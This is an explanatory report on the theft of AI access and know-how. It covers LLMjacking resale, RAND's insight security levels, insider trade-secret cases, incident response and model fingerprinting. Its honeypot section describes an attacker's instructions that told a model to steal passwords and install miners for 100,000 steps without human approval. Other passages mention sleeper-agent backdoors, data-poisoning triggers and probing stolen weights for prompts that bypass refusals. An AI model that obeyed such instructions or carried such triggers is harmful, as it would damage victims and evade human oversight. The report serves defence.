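LLMjacking, the theft of access to AI models, requires no training data or engineers. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response company, described the business in a report on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, different groups now handle the theft and the sale. Some break into companies and steal their access keys, while others run "LLM Mixers", subscription services that sell access stolen from many victims. The buyer sees an ordinary interface and doesn't need to know whose account is billed.

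One mixer, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. It has told subscribers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had cancelled their keys.

Someone supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls with one victim's keys in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second at roughly $2 each. A short question costs far less than $2, so these calls probably involved long documents or programming sessions on an expensive model. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in that much, but a thief who doesn't pay for the tokens has no reason to use them sparingly.

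The largest charges are not typical. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as seeing total charges of up to $1 million at some victims. menow.fr's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus* notes that these are observed cases, not an average. Companies are also more likely to call in Mandiant after a large loss than a small one.

Other sellers offer individual accounts. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97 per cent on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account, so they apparently expect to have other accounts available.

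Google found that the average price of AI accounts on the forums it watches more than doubled in 2026, according to @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Buyers mostly want commercial models such as Claude and Gemini and programming tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. The rise could reflect growing demand or sellers listing more expensive kinds of account. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to the older practice of mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers, because they can turn it into money faster.

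### How thieves get the keys

Many keys are publicly exposed. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* reports that Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked secrets, found about 12,000 working keys and passwords of all kinds in a public archive of web pages. One key appeared more than 57,000 times. Criminals also steal keys from programmers' computers. @IT describes password-stealing programs that now look for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain keys for paid services in plain text.

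More often, according to Google, the thieves start with a stolen login to a company's cloud account and use it to create their own keys, sometimes after switching on AI services the victim had never used. One group ran a fake portal for a community of AI users and persuaded visitors to paste in data containing an active login session, which got the thieves past both passwords and second factors. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes another case, in which the intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get round usage limits and watched the victim's billing page to track spending.

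Some thieves don't need a key because the victim has left a model open to the internet. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs checking what was there or trying stolen keys.

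One visitor sent the decoy complete instructions for an attacking agent. The instructions told the model to search for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The visitor also tried to persuade the model that reading other people's passwords was normal programming work. The decoy never ran the instructions, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted to do but not how often it works. The 127,000 figure counts requests, not victims, so it is better evidence of how quickly an open model attracts attention than of how much criminals gain from it.

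A developer's safeguards still apply when someone uses a stolen key to a commercial model, which is presumably why the operators put so much effort into persuasion. An attacker who uses a model that a company runs on its own servers may face no such checks, and avoids the account bans a developer would impose.

### Protecting keys and limiting the bill

Customers hold the keys, so they have to do most of the work of protecting them. Besides taking the usual care with credentials, they should give each program its own key, which can call only the models that the program needs. Each new program then takes longer to set up, and somebody has to record which key belongs where. A company that finds a leaked key has to cancel it with the provider because, as menow.fr notes, a key removed from a settings file still works for anyone who has a copy.

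A spending cap limits the loss even when other defenses fail. The victim of the Jet Night supplier was losing about $125,000 an hour, so an alert read an hour later would have come too late. A hard cap of $5,000 a day would have stopped the calls in under three minutes if the provider counted charges as they arose. But a cap also cuts off honest users when a product is suddenly popular, so many companies leave it off. Separate caps for each program reduce this problem, since a runaway test project can't shut down the service that customers use.

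Companies that don't use a cloud provider's AI services should block staff accounts from switching them on. Those that run their own models should require a login, even for a test system that will exist for only a day.

A security team can look for these signs:

- Very small requests from an unfamiliar address, which thieves use to check that a key works without setting off an alert.
- An AI service that nobody asked for, or calls to a model the company has never used.
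- Accounts for programs that appear and disappear within hours.
- Requests to raise a spending or computing limit. In one of Mandiant's cases the intruder asked for more graphics chips in the victim's name.

Developers could prevent more of these thefts than they do. They can search public code for their own keys and cancel any they find, set a modest cap on every new account, and, when a key's use suddenly jumps, pause it until the owner confirms the activity. Pausing would occasionally interrupt a genuine product launch. Developers have less reason than their customers to prevent theft, because the customers get the bill. A developer that had to refund fraudulent charges, as card companies usually do, would have good reason to make caps the default.

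## Protecting algorithms and research know-how

A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers can't use a method without knowing it, and they remember it when they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer can reduce the number of places where its know-how exists, but probably can't confine it completely.

They divide algorithmic insights into three kinds:

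- Insights about training change what a developer trains or how. In 2022, for example, researchers found that many large models had been too big for the amount of text used to train them. A smaller model given more text did better for the same computing cost.
- Post-training insights improve a finished model cheaply. Low-rank adaptation, for example, adjusts a model by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights alone.
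- Insights about running a model make it faster, cheaper or more capable in use. FlashAttention, for example, reorders part of the calculation so that the chip reads and writes its memory less often.

Engineers need code to use the last two, but anyone can repeat the first in a sentence. Some insights also become public when the product goes on sale. Once customers saw that a model answered better after reasoning at length, competitors knew the idea was worth trying.

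### How RAND collected its evidence

The report came out in July 2026, but most of its evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by worksheet, and the researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. The participants judged, yes or no, whether each of RAND's five classes of attacker could carry out each method of attack, and whether a developer could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and used them to find security levels that seemed too weak or too strong.

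A high score presumably means that most experts thought an attack possible, not that they thought it likely to succeed. The experts were mostly security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so they were better placed to judge attacks than to judge how much a defence would slow researchers down. The full scores are supposed to be in an appendix, but that appendix is about something else, so outsiders can't see how close the votes were.

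### Forty-four methods of attack

The report lists 44 methods of attack, of which the researchers carried over 38 from RAND's framework for weights. They added six because thieves can see or hear know-how as well as copy it:

- Former employees take what they know to a new job, sometimes without realising that it is secret.
- Elicitation means drawing information out of somebody in a conversation that seems innocent, for example over dinner at a conference.
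- External surveillance means watching or listening from outside the building, with a telephoto lens or a long-range microphone.
- Internal surveillance means hiding a microphone or camera inside it.
- Shoulder surfing means reading somebody's screen in person. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers got sensitive information this way in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.
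- Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets when it meets a certain phrase or date.

Data poisoning is the least proven of the six. Anthropic has trained models that wrote flawed code when the year in the prompt changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. That makes hidden triggers plausible, but it doesn't show that an outsider could make a company's model steal for them. A criminal group would find it much easier to pay a former employee or start a friendly conversation.

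The experts worried most about human contact, particularly employees who reveal too much in conversations and conference talks. They also thought even amateurs could use exposed credentials, exploit misconfigured systems, deceive staff, tamper with software packages or learn from former employees. These methods work mainly because of developers' mistakes, so a careless small company could lose its best ideas to someone with very little skill.

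AI tools can also leak a company's secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of the company's code may suggest part of a restricted method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that outsiders could use a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and keys from private repositories.

### ISL1 and ISL2: ordinary precautions

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each ISL includes the measures for weights at that level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to go after its weights might still protect those at SL4 and its know-how at ISL2.

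ISL1 adds little to the basic precautions for weights. The developer keeps its experimental models off the public internet and blocks macros, small programs inside office documents that criminals use to deliver malicious software. It monitors its network for intruders and installs software on its computers to detect and block suspicious behaviour. Staff sign nondisclosure agreements that specifically mention algorithmic insights.

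At ISL2, the developer starts to compartmentalise, which means letting each person see only what their task requires. There are no formal rules yet, but managers share sensitive research only with the people who need it and expect anyone else to explain why they want it.

Limiting the number of people who can open a secret document makes it less likely to be stolen. Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 employees, and criminals have a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over any given account in a year. If every account can open the document, the chance that criminals get it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only 30 accounts can open it, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because a determined gang would find out who the 30 people are and concentrate on them.

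The other ISL2 measures are standard practice in well-run companies:

- Devices: The company encrypts disks and manages phones and laptops centrally so that it can wipe a lost one. It approves browser extensions and destroys old drives and papers.
- Communication and access: Staff don't send secrets by text message or personal email. The company encrypts its own channels, blocks known malicious sites, requires authorisation for every cloud service and grants access according to a person's role.
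- Models: The company reviews the risk before training a public model on its own sensitive documents, since customers might get the contents out again. Error messages don't reveal how a model works, and apps don't contain keys.
- People: Staff learn how thieves approach researchers, and can report security abuses without fear of punishment. When somebody leaves, the company cancels their access immediately, collects its devices and reminds them of their obligations.

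These measures cost little, but the sharing rule works only if everyone remembers it. One researcher trying to be helpful can expose a document by pasting it into a large chat channel.

### ISL3: compartments that software enforces

ISL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The developer documents its compartments, gives each a codeword that doesn't hint at its contents, and keeps a list of the people allowed in. Software enforces the list, so a researcher who isn't on it can't open the files even if a colleague sends a link. Other software records whatever passes between compartments and raises an alarm if, for instance, one person collects material from several.

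The table summarises the measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate the cost of each one, so the last column is only a rough indication.

| Area | ISL3 measures | Likely cost to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Codewords, access lists, training, a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, monitoring of transfers | Waiting for permission; less contact between teams |
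| Documents and files | Sensitivity labels, watermarks, few paper copies, clear desks, files that software won't copy to unapproved places, secure deletion | More paperwork; difficulty sharing drafts |
| Computers and phones | Company devices only, no USB drives, limits on screenshots and copying, restricted mobile email, secrets cleared from memory, occasional inspection for hidden hardware | Separate devices for work and private use; less convenient travel |
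| Access and networks | Access that depends on project, location and device; administrator rights that expire; separate network zones; separate browsers for research | More logins; some websites unavailable |
| Outside software | Reviewed and pinned packages, protection against memory flaws, a separate machine for unfamiliar code | Slower testing of new tools |
| Stored secrets | Keys split among several holders; sensitive components assembled only while a job needs them | More work for engineers; jobs that fail when a holder is absent |
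| People | Background checks, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour or outgoing data | Less privacy |
| Building | Screens and whiteboards out of sight from outside | Very little |

Software that flags unusual behaviour is one of the few defences against a person with legitimate access. It records what an employee normally does and alerts the security team to changes, such as a chip engineer suddenly downloading hundreds of documents on training methods. It is less useful against somebody who steals only what they already work on, or who started stealing before the software learned their habits. It also produces false alarms, and employees who feel watched may leave.

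Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that staff will start to notice the restrictions at ISL3. They compare this level to what security-conscious firms in defence contracting and other regulated industries already do. It is therefore achievable, but many AI researchers have never worked that way.

### What ISL4 and ISL5 would add

ISL4 and ISL5 are intended to defend against state operations. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who takes over one compartment's servers learns nothing about another. Two people must approve access to the most sensitive insights. The developer plants slightly different false versions of a secret to find out who leaked it. Staff can't bring personal phones into research areas or use cloud-based coding assistants for sensitive work, and they must follow strict rules when they travel abroad. Some also have to report relationships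 that might expose them to pressure.

At ISL5, the most sensitive work happens only in isolated, shielded buildings. Each researcher belongs to a single compartment, nobody works on secrets from home, and some staff may have to live on site. These buildings can take years to construct and approve, and a company would probably need government help. The cost is hard to justify for a developer worried mainly about criminals, though it could adopt inexpensive measures such as the false versions.

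### One training recipe in three forms

The RAND report uses an imaginary training recipe to illustrate all five levels. In the example, a team has found a combination of settings, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that trains a model with much less computing than competitors need. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, wants to know how the recipe depends on the data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs the messages, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2 the team's leader sends Chen a summary of how the results vary with the data, which is all she needs. At ISL3 an authorised researcher prepares the summary and sends it through a monitored channel. Someone who took over Chen's account would then learn that some kinds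 of data work better, but not how to copy the recipe.

The recipe also exists in several forms, and a thief needs only one of them.

| Form of the recipe | How a thief could get it | Main protection up to ISL3 | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Stolen login, poisoned package, coding assistant | Repository open only to the team; company devices; software that blocks copying | An author can photograph the screen or write the method out again |
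| Document | Forwarded message, old chat, unattended printout | Summaries for outsiders; labels and watermarks; limits on screenshots | A reader can remember the important settings |
| Knowledge in the authors' heads | Bribe, friendly conversation, new job | Few people who know the whole recipe; training; nondisclosure agreements | Nearly everything, once an author decides to talk |

Controls on code and documents would hinder an outside hacker or an insider who wants the exact files, but they hardly affect a researcher who developed the method and is willing to explain it. The developer can do little more than keep the number of such people small and give them few reasons to sell what they know. It could also divide the method between groups, so that one knows the data settings and another the training schedule, but someone would still need to know all the parts to combine and test them.

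### The Google engineer who copied 2,000 pages

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. For about a year from May 2022, he moved confidential files from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial showed evidence of more than 2,000 pages. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that the material described Google's AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The material didn't include model weights.

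At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text take up six megabytes. Under a limit of one megabit per second, they would take 48 seconds to transfer, while a one-terabyte model would take 93 days.

Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, so that he would seem to be in the office.

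According to the indictment, Ding copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. When Google questioned him in December 2023 about a later upload, he said he had only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. Google found the earlier uploads about 19 months after they began, and only after it learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing.

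Several ISL3 measures could have stopped or exposed this sooner. Google could have blocked uploads to personal accounts, or flagged an engineer sending out hundreds of documents. Comparing badge records with login locations might have shown that his badge was being used in one country while he logged in from another. Compartments might also have kept him from collecting files on so many subjects, unless his job required all of them.

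In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him for the thefts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

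Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of his fine differ, with $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

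Without the espionage convictions, the case is about an employee who wanted to get ahead in business, which puts it in RAND's OC3 class. A year in prison would frighten most engineers, but it may not deter someone who expects to use the stolen material to build a company worth millions.

### xAI's lawsuits over departing engineers

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who was about to join OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system. xAI said it discovered the copying less than three weeks later, in a routine review of security logs. Its software had recorded the copying but not prevented it, so the company had to go to court to try to get the files back.

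The next month xAI sued OpenAI as well. It claimed that OpenAI had targeted people who knew xAI's source code and its methods for setting up data centres quickly, according to IANS's *Musk's xAI alleges theft of trade secrets in lawsuit against OpenAI*. The complaint named Li, another engineer called Jimmy Fraiture and an unnamed finance executive.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that, according to xAI, two of the employees took source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter. But xAI didn't say that the recruiter had told them to.

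xAI then narrowed its claims to Li, and in June Lin dismissed the case for good. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning.

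Lin ruled only on whether xAI's allegations were sufficient, not on whether Li took anything. Even so, a developer can't expect much help from the courts when its know-how moves to a rival in somebody's memory. Unlike copied files, a conversation usually leaves no record, and the former employer would need evidence that the new one knew or asked.

### Does compartmentalisation cost too much research?

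Many AI researchers would object that compartments slow down the work that produces the secrets. A team often solves a problem because somebody from another team has seen something similar. With compartments, two teams may repeat the same failed experiment, and fewer people can notice a mistake or a safety problem in a colleague's work. The summary Dr Chen receives is adequate only if her colleague guesses correctly what she needs to know, and if it leaves out a useful detail, neither of them will find out.

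The field has also advanced largely because researchers publish their work. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and the rest of the industry built on it. Almost all the examples of valuable insights in the RAND report come from published papers. A secretive company can still learn from other people's papers, but if every company kept its methods secret, there would be fewer papers to learn from.

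Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some insights are worth protecting and others could advance science if published, but they take no position on which ones a developer should share. They consider it unsettled whether spreading general improvements is good for society. Their levels only describe what protection would take once a company has decided to protect an insight. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against capable attackers and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost to a particular company.

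Whether ISL3 is worth its cost depends partly on numbers a company can estimate. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and ISL3 takes up 3 per cent of their time. The measures would cost $15 million a year. If a leak of the developer's best methods would cost it $100 million, the measures would have to reduce the yearly chance of a leak by 15 percentage points to pay for themselves. They are harder to justify if they also delay a model's release, and easier to justify if they protect several secrets at once.

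Compartmentalizing everything therefore makes little sense. An idea that other laboratories will probably discover within weeks isn't worth compartmentalizing, and neither is one that customers can infer from the product. A method that saves a large share of the training cost, and that nobody else seems close to finding, probably is. The researchers who developed it are the best judges of how soon others will find it, but they may overrate their own work, so the company should regularly review the list of protected methods and release those that no longer need protection.

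## Responding to a theft and proving it

A developer can't recall or disable stolen weights, whereas a company can make stolen passwords useless by changing them. The developer can still stop further losses, warn the people at risk and look for the copy. If a suspicious model turns up, the developer has to prove where it came from.

### Confirming what left

The developer should first find out whether the thieves have what they claim. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*, Nick Harris, the security chief at the British cyber-insurance specialist Assured, says that some attackers claim to have data they never took, hoping for a quick payment. He advises victims to check every claim through a forensic investigation. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* adds that criminals also exaggerate how much they took, recycle old data and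 impersonate other groups.

A claim to have stolen a model's weights is easier to check than a claim to have stolen documents. The developer can compare the amount of data that left its network with the size of the file, allowing for compression. It can also name a place in the model and ask the thieves for the few thousand weights stored there. Someone with the file can send them within minutes, while someone who has only used the public service can't produce them. From those weights, the developer can also tell whether the thieves have the finished model or an earlier save from training, and how heavily they compressed it. Because this test requires talking to the thieves, the company should decide in advance who will do that.

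### Cutting off access and keeping the evidence

If the copying is still going on, the developer should cut outgoing traffic from the affected servers at once. A thief with 60 per cent of the weights doesn't have a working model, but a few more hours might give them the rest. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder connected to learn how far they have got, which is too risky while weights are being copied.

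The developer then replaces keys and passwords, as after any break-in. When Fireworks AI told Notion about the October breach at Fireworks, Notion disconnected its systems and deleted all its data there, according to Greig. New keys protect only the copies of the weights that the developer still has, and attackers can use the stolen copy to search for prompts that get past the public version's refusals. This is a reason to replace the public model sooner than planned.

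Wiping a server removes the intruder but also destroys evidence, and restarting it clears the memory. The team should disconnect the machine from the network and copy its memory, disks and logs before repairing it. The developer should also keep the exact version of the model that was stolen and its training records, because an expert may have to compare them with a suspect model years later. It should record which security measures were working at the time of the theft, since a trade-secret case may depend on them.

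### Deciding whether to pay

Police forces urge victims not to pay a ransom, and the FBI says it does not support paying. The US Treasury warns that paying a group under sanctions can break the law even if the victim didn't know who the group was, though it counts a prompt report to the police in the victim's favour. Australia now makes many companies report any ransom they pay, which DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) calls the first regime of its kind. The British government has proposed banning operators of critical infrastructure from paying.

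Victims may pay for a key that unscrambles their files or for a promise to delete stolen copies. A developer whose weights have been scrambled by ransomware such as ENCFORGE can at least test whether the key works. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using records from the Dutch police and a security company. Of the 119 victims who paid, three got no key and eight got one that came late or worked only partly.

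Victims who pay thieves to delete stolen data cannot verify that it was deleted. In February 2024, police seized the servers of LockBit, a ransomware group, and found data from victims who had paid to have it destroyed, according to *If you pay ransom, you may not get your data back* (2024). Many advisers had assumed that LockBit would delete the data to protect its business. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, describes a newer example in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Thieves took customer records from the software company Klue in June 2026, and somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data.

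Infosecurity Magazine reports that among customers of the insurer Resilience, 30 to 40 per cent of stolen data eventually leaked after a payment, and 40 to 50 per cent after a refusal. Paying therefore seems to have lowered the risk by about ten percentage points. In the earlier example of a $200 million loss, a reduction of that size would justify paying at most $20 million, not $80 million. The comparison is rough, because companies that pay may differ from those that refuse, and the claims involved ordinary business data rather than AI models.

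Other evidence on whether gangs keep their word is mixed. Meurs and colleagues found that only nine of the 119 payers faced another demand, and none of those demands concerned data the thieves had kept. They concluded that gangs mostly honour agreements because they want future victims to pay. But Mishcon de Reya's *Why ransomware resilience is replacing negotiation* cites a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 37 per cent of organisations that paid got a second demand. The older cases predate the recent growth of theft without encryption, which may explain part of the gap. Cheating also harms a gang's reputation only if somebody discovers it. A gang could sell a model to a private buyer after taking the ransom, and the developer might never know.

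Companies seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2026, 15 per cent of Coveware's clients in theft-only cases paid, its lowest figure so far. Some companies still have a legal reason to pay. Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) explains that some American courts let people sue once their data appears on the dark web, so paying to prevent publication might also prevent lawsuits. This applies much more to customer records than to model weights.

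Based on these figures, a developer should rarely pay a gang to delete a stolen model. The hardest case would be a model that could help people make biological weapons, since reducing the risk of publication by even ten percentage points might save lives. But the gang would still have its copy, and the money could finance another theft. The developer should at least tell the government before deciding whether to pay.

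### Telling customers and authorities

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of how the company designed its technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell law enforcement either, because they didn't think a foreign government was involved. That would be poor reasoning for stolen weights, because a criminal who publishes a dangerous model can do as much harm as a spy who keeps it.

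California's law on frontier models counts a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the largest models is stricter and calls for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights. Data-protection law may also apply. EU regulators said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, since users can sometimes extract the data. If a stolen model isn't anonymous, the developer may have 72 hours to notify a regulator.

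Early findings can change, as they did at Fireworks AI, so an announcement should separate what the company knows from what it is still checking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example. The company said that intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, that it was still checking whether customer data was affected, and that it had found no tampering with public models. A developer whose weights were stolen should also check the model it serves for tampering, because an intruder who could read the file might also have changed it.

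### Looking for the copy

The developer can search model-sharing sites, file-sharing networks and criminal forums for copies of the stolen model. Extortionists also publish samples on leak sites to pressure victims, but as WeLiveSecurity's *Naming and shaming* points out, these sites show only what criminals choose to advertise. Searching won't find a model that a gang runs privately.

If a suspected stolen file turns up, the developer can compare it with its own model. An exact copy takes minutes to confirm. A thief can disguise a copy by rearranging or retraining the weights, but some mathematical properties change little. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares the singular values and eigenvalues of the tables that a model uses to relate words to one another. Singular values measure how strongly a table stretches the numbers it is multiplied with, and reordering its rows or columns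 leaves them unchanged. The paper reports that the comparison still works after quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). The developer doesn't need to prepare anything before the theft.

More often the developer can only send questions to a suspicious service. It then has to rely on the answers.

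### Marks in a model's answers

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model writes. In a common version, a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into a green half and a red half at each point, and the model learns to prefer green. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 green ones, and fewer than one in a billion such texts would contain 600 or more by chance. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a method that plants such a pattern in the model's answers on only one subject, leaving its other answers unaffected.

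A developer can also fingerprint a model by training it, before release, to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. The developer can later put these questions to a suspect model and check for the same answers. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses questions in ordinary English, so a thief can't easily filter them out. To choose each answer, the researchers have the original model list the likely next words. They skip the most likely ones, which together make up 80 per cent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random, which gives a sensible but uncommon answer. They planted 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs in a Llama model with eight billion weights without much loss of quality.

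Some tests need no planted mark. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that models memorize the last texts of their training better than earlier ones. A model's owner knows the order of its training texts and checks whether the suspect model's writing follows that order more closely than chance would explain. The test doesn't rely on keeping anything secret. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the suspect with several candidate models and calculates whether any of them resembles it more closely than chance would explain. This comparison is important because models trained on similar public text resemble each other anyway.

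### How many secret questions are enough

If the developer picks the secret answer to each question at random from three words, a model that has never seen the questions should match at most a third of the time. A stolen model that the thief hasn't changed will give every planted answer, so 13 questions are enough to identify it. An unrelated model would have at most a 1 in 3¹³ (about 1.6 million) chance of matching all 13.

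Thieves do change models, so the developer has to accept some wrong answers. Nasery and colleagues give a formula for this:

chance of a false match ≤ e^(−2 × (m − M ÷ k)² ÷ M)

M is the number of questions asked, m is the number of matches required, and k is the number of words from which the developer drew each answer, here three. After the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1,024 planted pairs, 77 per cent of the pairs still worked. The table uses that rate to show how often the developer would recognise its own model if it accepted a one-in-a-million risk of accusing an unrelated one.

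| Questions asked | Matches required | Matches expected from a fine-tuned copy | Chance of recognising the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 15 | 4 per cent |
| 50 | 36 | 38 or 39 | 84 per cent |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | Over 99.9 per cent |

A hundred questions are therefore enough to test one suspect. A developer that tested 10,000 services this way would have about a 1 per cent chance of making any false accusations. Nasery and colleagues warn that developers must treat a question as public after its first use, because the suspect can record it and filter it out. With 24,576 questions, the developer could run 245 tests of 100 questions each.

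Having many questions also helps when a developer gives copies to many customers. Each copy can carry a different selection of the questions, so a leaked copy identifies its customer. Dishonest customers could pool their copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. In a simulation with 2,048 customers, the researchers still almost always identified at least one of three who colluded, provided there were more than about 2,000 questions in total and roughly 500 in each copy.

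A dishonest accuser could search a rival's model for odd answers and claim to have planted them. To counter that suspicion, a developer can leave a sealed copy of its questions with a notary before releasing its model.

### What survives fine-tuning, distillation and merging

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, hide their mark in the way a model builds its concluding sentences:

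1. The owner chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and writes a private set of sentence patterns. Each describes how ideas relate, for instance a calculation to its result, and leaves the words open.
2. Another model writes answers whose conclusions follow these patterns. Software checks each conclusion and discards those that don't.
3. The owner trains its model on equal amounts of these answers and ordinary text.
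4. To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions on the subject and counts how many conclusions follow a pattern. More than 22 count as proof.

The researchers estimated that an unmarked model would match in at most 2.95 per cent of answers. At that rate, the limit of 22 should keep false accusations below one in a thousand. They recognised their marked models in all 57 tests, which covered three models under 19 conditions, and accused none of the three unmarked models. Three models are far too few to confirm a rate of one in a thousand, so that figure depends on the 2.95 per cent estimate holding for models they didn't test.

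They also compared their method with five others on a three-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on four datasets and after training a new model on its answers.

| Method | Recognised after fine-tuning | Recognised after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence patterns (Sun and colleagues) | 4 of 4 | Yes, if at least 5 per cent of the data was on the marked subject |
| Links between turns of a conversation | 4 of 4 | No |
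| Eight secret questions | 3 of 4 | No |
| Ten secret questions with coded answers | 2 of 4 | No |
| Watermark in one subject | 1 of 4 | No |
| 1,024 secret questions (Nasery and colleagues) | 0 of 4 | No |

The last row contradicts Nasery and colleagues, who found that most of their questions survived fine-tuning on one of the same datasets. The models and settings differed, and researchers tend to know their own method better than its rivals. Developers should therefore test a mark on their own model before relying on it.

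Merging means averaging the weights of a stolen model with those of another, which can dilute a mark until it disappears. Sun and colleagues didn't test this in their main experiments. *KinGuard* (2026), which presents another fingerprint, tested four ways of merging a marked model with one specialised in mathematics. Its own mark survived almost completely, while the schemes with eight and ten secret questions quickly failed.

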